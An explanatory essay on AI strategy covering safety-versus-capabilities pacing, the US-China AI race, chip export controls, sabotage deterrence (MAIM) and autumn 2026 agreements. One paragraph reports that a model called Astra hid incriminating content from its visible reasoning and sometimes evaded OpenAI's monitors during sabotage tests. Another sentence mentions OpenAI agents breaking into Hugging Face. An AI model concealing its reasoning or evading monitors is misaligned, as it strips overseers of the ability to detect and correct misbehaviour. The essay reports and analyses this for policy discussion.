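Suppose that, at the present pace, reliable safety methods are six years away and dangerous AI is four years away. A project that doubles the pace of safety research would produce the methods in three years, in time for every company to use them. But if the same project also makes capabilities advance 40 percent faster, dangerous AI would arrive in about 2.9 years, slightly before the methods are ready.

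Much safety research also helps capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes the model better behaved and easier to sell. Anthropic acknowledges a debate about whether this work counts as safety research, and argues that it does, since later safety methods built on it. The company says it generally does not publish work that only improves capabilities.

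Dai would have preferred to delay AI and invest in methods such as embryo selection to produce more exceptionally intelligent people, who could then work on safety. Byrnes objects that existing geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, so having more of them would speed up both.

| Strategy | What counts as success | Does the company need to lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Build safe AI first | The careful company wins, its AI is safe, and nobody builds an unsafe one afterwards | Yes |
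| Race to the top | Other companies become more careful than they would have been | No, but it helps |
| Speed up safety more than capabilities | Every developer has reliable safety methods before anyone can build dangerous AI | Only as far as the research needs frontier models |

The strategies also differ in whether to share discoveries. A company that only wants to win has a reason to keep a useful safety method secret, while one that wants safety to advance everywhere should publish it. *The Checklist*, an essay by an Anthropic safety researcher, argues that the company's safety work depends in large part on access to frontier technology. That is a good reason to stay close to the frontier, but not necessarily to push it forward.

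The evidence from Astra on whether safety is keeping up is mixed. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, monitors flagged it for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor. But it was better at controlling what it wrote in its visible reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating there. When testers told it to attempt sabotage, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors. A model that misbehaves less often but is harder to catch may be safer to use today, but researchers will find it harder to know whether they can trust the next one.

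## Should a country try to win the AI race?

The argument that a careful company should build advanced AI first is also made about countries, with the United States in the company's place and China usually as the rival. Unlike companies, governments can ban exports, make their own companies work together, spy on a rival, sign treaties and, at worst, go to war.

People who talk about winning the AI race may want either of two things. Most American politicians want to keep a general lead over China in technology. A smaller group wants the United States to be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Katzke and Futerman (2025) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that a country can pursue a general lead without racing to superintelligence, for example by building chip factories and helping its industries use AI.

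### The case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended acquiring artificial general intelligence through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

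The argument has four steps:

1. The first state to build superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage over all the others.
2. China will keep trying to build it whatever the United States does.
3. A dictatorship with that advantage could dominate other countries and make its rule at home permanent.
4. A large American lead would prevent this and leave time to make the technology safe.

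Amodei holds a version of this view. He opposes a halt partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. In an October 2024 essay, he called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without a serious rival.

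The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, made winning the AI race official policy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recounts that the administration promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

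The fourth step makes racing attractive even to people who fear losing control of AI. Aschenbrenner argued that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the United States could use part of that lead to work on alignment. It could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. A country is in some ways better placed than a company to slow down for safety. If Anthropic slows down alone, OpenAI may overtake it within weeks, but a government could slow all its companies together and lose ground only to foreign ones.

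Katzke and Futerman oppose racing, but they give an example that shows the argument for it at its strongest. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control, building first looks like the smaller risk.

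In this example, waiting would become the safer choice if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20 percent to 5 percent. The answer also depends on whose interests count. A government may consider defeat by a rival as bad as human extinction, but most of the world's people would presumably rather live under a foreign power's influence than die.

### Restricting China's chips

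Export controls on chips are the main tool for staying ahead. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. The best American chip that Chinese companies can buy is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and its sale requires a licence. Having fewer chips limits how many experiments Chinese developers can run, how large a model they can train and how many customers they can serve.

The formula Tadepalli uses for software progress implies, as a rough estimate, that a country with as many researchers as its rival but a quarter of the experiment compute would progress at about 54 percent of its rival's pace. That would seriously slow its research but not stop it.

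Chinese companies have several ways around the controls, and American officials have tried to close them one at a time:

| Way around the controls | American response |
|---|---|
| Buying chips through another country | New licence requirements for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| Renting chips in a foreign data centre | A rule that data centres serving companies from China and certain other countries must identify their end users |
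| Making chips in China | Bills in the Senate to make allies such as the Netherlands and Japan match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers |

The rules on licences and rented chips took effect on 16 November 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that they fill 132 pages and that the Commerce Department skipped the usual public consultation by using a procedure often reserved for emergencies. Data centres, chip factories and exporters must find out whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls their customers, even indirectly.

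The government acted after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of sending advanced Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed had also rented computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies. Johnson cites reports that its deals with Nvidia were worth $12 billion. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The new rules came more than a year after that, and AI developers can train several generations of models in the time the government took to respond.

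Politics may have contributed to the delay. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back restrictions to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. If officials relax export controls whenever trade talks go well, the controls will be less effective than they look on paper.

It is hard to tell how much the controls have achieved. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the best public American models, and well ahead of the best American open-weight model. This suggests the controls have had little effect, because a country badly short of chips and relying on its own research should have fallen further behind each year. But Chinese developers can learn from published methods and from American models' outputs, which may hide the effect of the shortage. They might also have taken the lead if they could have bought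 every chip they wanted. And benchmark scores do not measure how many copies of a model a country can run, which could matter more once AI agents do much of the country's work.

Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". He was defending his government's policy, so this is weak evidence about Chinese chipmaking. If he is right about the orders, the controls are giving China another reason to make its own chips. Chinese production could eventually weaken American control over supply, and it would make an agreement harder to verify, since most plans for tracking chips begin at the few factories that now make them.

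A government can impose export controls without racing for superintelligence. The controls can delay a rival, keep chips from terrorists, or give diplomats something to trade for an agreement. They support the case for racing only if the country imposing them has a good use for the extra time.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind the race to superintelligence and argue that they make racing a mistake. One assumption is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. That would require AI to improve so suddenly that rivals cannot catch up, and to overcome their nuclear deterrents, perhaps by finding their submarines or shooting down their missiles. The other assumption is that governments understand this advantage and act rationally to protect themselves.

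If so, China has as much reason to stop an American project as the United States has to finish it. It could attack data centres and chip factories with hackers or conventional missiles, and might gamble that the United States would not answer a limited attack with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger:

- China does not realise what superintelligence would mean, in which case it is not racing either.
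- The United States keeps the project secret, which is unlikely because of its size.
- China thinks it can win, in which case the race is too close for the United States to have a lead to spend on safety.

Spying creates a similar problem. If Chinese spies can steal the research, as Soviet spies did from the Manhattan Project, the American lead disappears. If they can't, China may see force as its only remaining option.

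A project that avoided war could still lose control of its AI. An AI that could overpower the Chinese armed forces could presumably overpower the American ones too. The sudden improvement that would put it beyond China's reach would also leave its developers little time to test it.

Even if the AI obeyed its owners, a few people would control it. They would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the rest of the American armed forces as over China, which would make a coup much easier. A rushed, secret project would also give voters and legislators little say over the AI's use, even though advocates of racing want to protect democracy.

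Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, in which each country would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each country's payoff is 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 percent likely to do the same. So an agreement could work even with poor monitoring.

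That low figure depends on how much a country values winning alone:

| Payoff for racing alone | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 12 | No level is enough |

A government that expected to control its superintelligence and survive any attack might put the payoff at 12, and would then race even if it were certain its rival would not. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to think this would be a mistake, but a government might make it anyway. The payoff for a country's leaders may also differ from the payoff for its people, since the leaders would hold the new power.

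The argument about war is less secure than the rest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* agrees that a race could lead to war, especially over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. But officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late in the race, and a nuclear power seems unlikely to attack another over research that looks harmless. Katzke and Futerman treat China as either fully aware of the danger or unaware of it, but China could easily be worried enough to fund its own AI companies without being worried enough to bomb American ones.

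They also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from ordinary AI, which would make a ban easier to check. That expectation looked more plausible when they wrote. The companies most likely to build superintelligence now sell their models to millions of customers, and their research and commercial work often use the same kinds of chips.

Some scholars doubt that the leader in AI would gain a decisive advantage at all. The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear powers could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. If he is right, a Chinese lead would be less frightening and war would be less likely, but countries would also have much less reason to race.

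### What would the winner do next?

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern Branwen asks what the United States would do with its lead if it built human-level AI a year before China. China would then know that such an AI was possible, have some idea of how to build it, and have every reason to hurry.

Gwern lists several things the United States could do with a lead in AI: hack Chinese AI projects on a massive scale, seek a United Nations ban backed by air strikes, share the technology with China to appease it, or simply enjoy a year of rapid economic growth. Hacking and air strikes could start a war, sharing the technology would give away the lead, and a year of growth would leave the original problem unsolved. Gwern doubts that a government would choose a drastic plan over an easier stopgap. Gwern also does not count asking the AI for ideas as a plan, because good advice would not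 help if the government refused to carry out the only solutions that would work.

The Manhattan Project is a precedent for the AI race. Its founders feared a German bomb, but the project continued after they learned that Germany had no serious rival project. The United States then had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years, but did not use that time to stop the Soviet Union from getting them.

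Aschenbrenner's answer is to use the lead to set up international safety rules. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that the United States would have to care enough about safety to try, and would then have to frighten China into accepting the rules or disarm it. Other countries would have to accept them too. A 2020 survey found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards artificial general intelligence, although most had far fewer resources than today's leading companies.

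Supporters of racing can also reply that a one-year lead might be enough if AI was by then improving itself, because the American lead would grow and China might never catch up. That answers Gwern's question, but it relies on the same runaway progress that makes losing control of AI most likely. A more modest reply is that a temporary lead helps defence. In a year, the United States could repair a great deal of vulnerable software and develop vaccines against likely engineered diseases. This benefit is too small to justify a crash programme, but it is a good reason to keep a general lead.

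### Is China racing for superintelligence?

The second step in the case for winning is the claim that China will not stop racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, questions whether China is racing at all. He concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if politicians think regulation would let China win.

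There is some evidence for his view. Chinese officials do not talk publicly as if they were trying to build superintelligence first, and China has not kept its AI research as secret as a nuclear programme. Moonshot even publishes the parameters of its best models. The small number of H200 orders also supports his view, because a government desperate to reach superintelligence first would probably buy every chip it could. However, China might instead be refusing the chips to avoid depending on an American supplier.

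None of this can rule out a secret project. The Soviet biological weapons programme showed that public statements are a poor guide to secret work. Publishing models is also a sensible strategy for a company that is behind and wants users, and the company might stop publishing if it took the lead. Chinese interest in superintelligence may be growing too.

It is also unclear how hard the United States is racing. It allows H200 chips to be sold to China, which it would be unlikely to do if it believed the first superintelligence would decide the fate of the world. Both governments seem to want strong AI industries, but neither seems committed to putting superintelligence ahead of everything else. American talk of a race could change that, because Chinese leaders who believe it may feel they have to join in. If China isn't racing, an American crash programme could prompt it to start. But if the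 United States holds back, a secret Chinese project could take the lead. Better intelligence on Chinese projects would reduce both risks and cost far less than a crash programme.

### Invention, use and regulation

A country can be first to invent a technology without being first to benefit from it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose work with Allan Dafoe compares AI to electricity, emphasises how widely a country uses a general-purpose technology. Katzke and Futerman draw on this work to argue that if AI improves gradually, its benefits will spread across borders, and a country can stay competitive without being at the frontier. China could then fall a few months behind another country in research and still gain more from AI if its factories, hospitals and armed forces adopted it faster.

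This argument fails if progress is so sudden that the first superintelligence decides the race before anyone else has time to adopt it. People who expect that will care most about invention, while those who expect slower change should worry more about training workers, building power stations and reorganising companies. Export controls could matter in both cases, because a country needs chips to use AI widely as well as to invent it. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that a nation's power may come to depend on how many advanced AI chips it has, since each one can run AI workers.

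The goal of winning is also used as an argument against safety rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums it up as winning first and tidying up later. The argument depends on three claims: that deregulation gives a country a lasting lead, that safety rules slow innovation a lot, and that the extra speed makes the country safer overall. Abiri rejects all three.

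His evidence against a lasting lead is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. Those figures date from 2024 and 2025, and gaps tend to shrink when good models approach the maximum score on a test. But Raschka's more recent figures also suggest a lead of months, at least for public models.

Abiri is less convincing when he argues that regulation helps innovation. He cites a pilot programme in which 67 percent of participants said that a government risk framework had streamlined their work. Companies that join a pilot are probably more favourable to it than others, and the framework was voluntary, so the result is weak evidence about strict laws.

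It is easier to defend safety rules by weighing their benefits against their drawbacks. If a rule slowed American companies by 5 percent and did not slow Chinese ones, the United States would lose 18 days of progress a year, or about a fifth of a three-month lead. That is too much for a rule that only creates paperwork, but it could be worthwhile for one that prevents a serious accident. Some rules would even protect the lead. If China stole the parameters of the best American model, the United States could immediately lose an advantage that took years of investment to build, so a law that made AI companies improve their security might do more to keep the country ahead than one that let them move faster.

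### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject an American Manhattan Project, but they also doubt that voluntary restraint will work. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they propose deterrence by *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, a name that echoes the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Each state is deterred from trying to dominate the others with AI because it knows its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by secretly interfering with a training run and, if that failed, bomb the data centre.

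The idea requires very little trust, because China doesn't have to believe American promises as long as it can wreck an American project, and the reverse is also true. Each country also has a reason to sabotage the other's project whether or not it would succeed, because a superintelligence that escaped control would threaten them as much as one that obeyed a rival. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this situation already exists, because AI projects are easy to sabotage. To make it stable, they recommend that governments agree on how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

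MAIM works best against an enormous project in a known place. A rival can easily spot a data centre as big as Colossus 2. But a state cannot sabotage a project it has not found, and a capable government may be able to hide 10,000 or more advanced chips. The threat of sabotage also gives governments a reason to hide their data centres, put them underground or spread the work over many sites, all of which weaken deterrence.

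A rival that finds a secret project's data centre may still fail to stop the project. The model may have been copied elsewhere, and researchers can remember a discovery after their chips are destroyed. If, for example, the rival has a 60 percent chance of finding the project in time and a 70 percent chance of then sabotaging it successfully, the project has a 58 percent chance of surviving. A government that expected a decisive strategic advantage might accept those odds, especially if it thought the rival would be afraid to strike.

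Timing is a further problem. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. Under MAIM, it has to strike first, at a project that may look like ordinary commercial research. AI companies improve their models continually, so there is no obvious moment when a legitimate product becomes a bid for world domination. A government that acts too early may start a war over a legitimate project, but if it waits for proof, it may be too late. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognise this difficulty, and class preparing cyberattacks on data centres as a fairly manageable technical problem but deciding on thresholds and signalling intentions as a much messier one.

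Two other critics, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, were blunter, titling their response *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Still, fear of sabotage might discourage the largest and most open bids for dominance and give both sides a reason to negotiate. But fear of sabotage is a poor substitute for an agreement, because MAIM itself depends on rivals sharing information and knowing where each other's limits are.

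### What rivals agreed in autumn 2026

People who think rivals can't cooperate on AI usually cite the pressures on them. Events in autumn 2026 partly test this view. In September, Altman and Musk backed Amodei's call for pacing, although their companies compete fiercely with his. The companies have not yet agreed on a limit to how fast they advance.

The American and Chinese governments made some progress the same month, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round planned for November, and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

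If American AI agents broke into a Chinese bank or power company, as OpenAI's did into Hugging Face, Chinese officials would need to know quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. A call through the incident channel could prevent retaliation if the Americans knew what had happened and the Chinese believed them.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not launch any major military operation without a human being involved. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip and said that competition over AI would not affect it. The agreement's effect depends largely on what counts as "major" and how much the human does. An officer with ten seconds to approve an AI's recommendation is involved, but is not really making the decision.

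The two leaders differed on wider rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. This doesn't fit the usual American argument that the United States would accept limits if China did. But Xi gave up nothing by making the call, and a leader whose country is behind has an obvious interest in slowing the country ahead.

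The same suspicion applies to American proposals. Amodei says his plan would preserve the American lead, and it would leave approaching China until last, so Chinese officials could reasonably see it as an attempt to keep American companies dominant in the market. The Soviet Union raised a similar objection to the Baruch Plan.

The United States and China can cooperate on AI to some extent. They reached an agreement in Shenzhen three days after the United States tightened its chip controls, which suggests that they can compete and negotiate at the same time. But nothing they announced limits training runs, chips or research, so the claim that neither will give up a chance of winning remains untested.

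### Agreements without trust

The Cold War offers a model for governments that want less danger without ending their rivalry. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. They later limited some missiles during *détente*, a period of relaxed tension. Throughout, they kept spying on each other and supporting opposite sides in wars.

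Each side of such an agreement needs to believe that it would probably notice serious cheating and could respond before the other side benefited, but it does not need to think the other side is honest. These conditions are much easier to meet for some promises than for others. If China secretly broke a promise to report AI accidents, the United States would lose some useful information, but if China secretly built a superintelligence, the United States might have no chance to respond. Dodge and Hochberg, who expect China to cheat on any AI treaty, therefore have a stronger case against a ban on superintelligence than against the agreements made so far.

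Safety research may be a good place for the United States and China to start cooperating. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that they could work together on it even if every other initiative failed. Each would benefit if the other learned to control its AI, because an AI that escaped from a Chinese laboratory could harm Americans too. They would have to choose the topics carefully, since many safety methods also make models more capable. Ways to detect misbehaving agents or shut them down after an accident would probably be safer to share than new training methods.

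To limit frontier development, governments would need verification and would also have to settle what to do about the chip controls, which China resents and which the United States might have to relax in return for inspections. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over chips was still unresolved after the November meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
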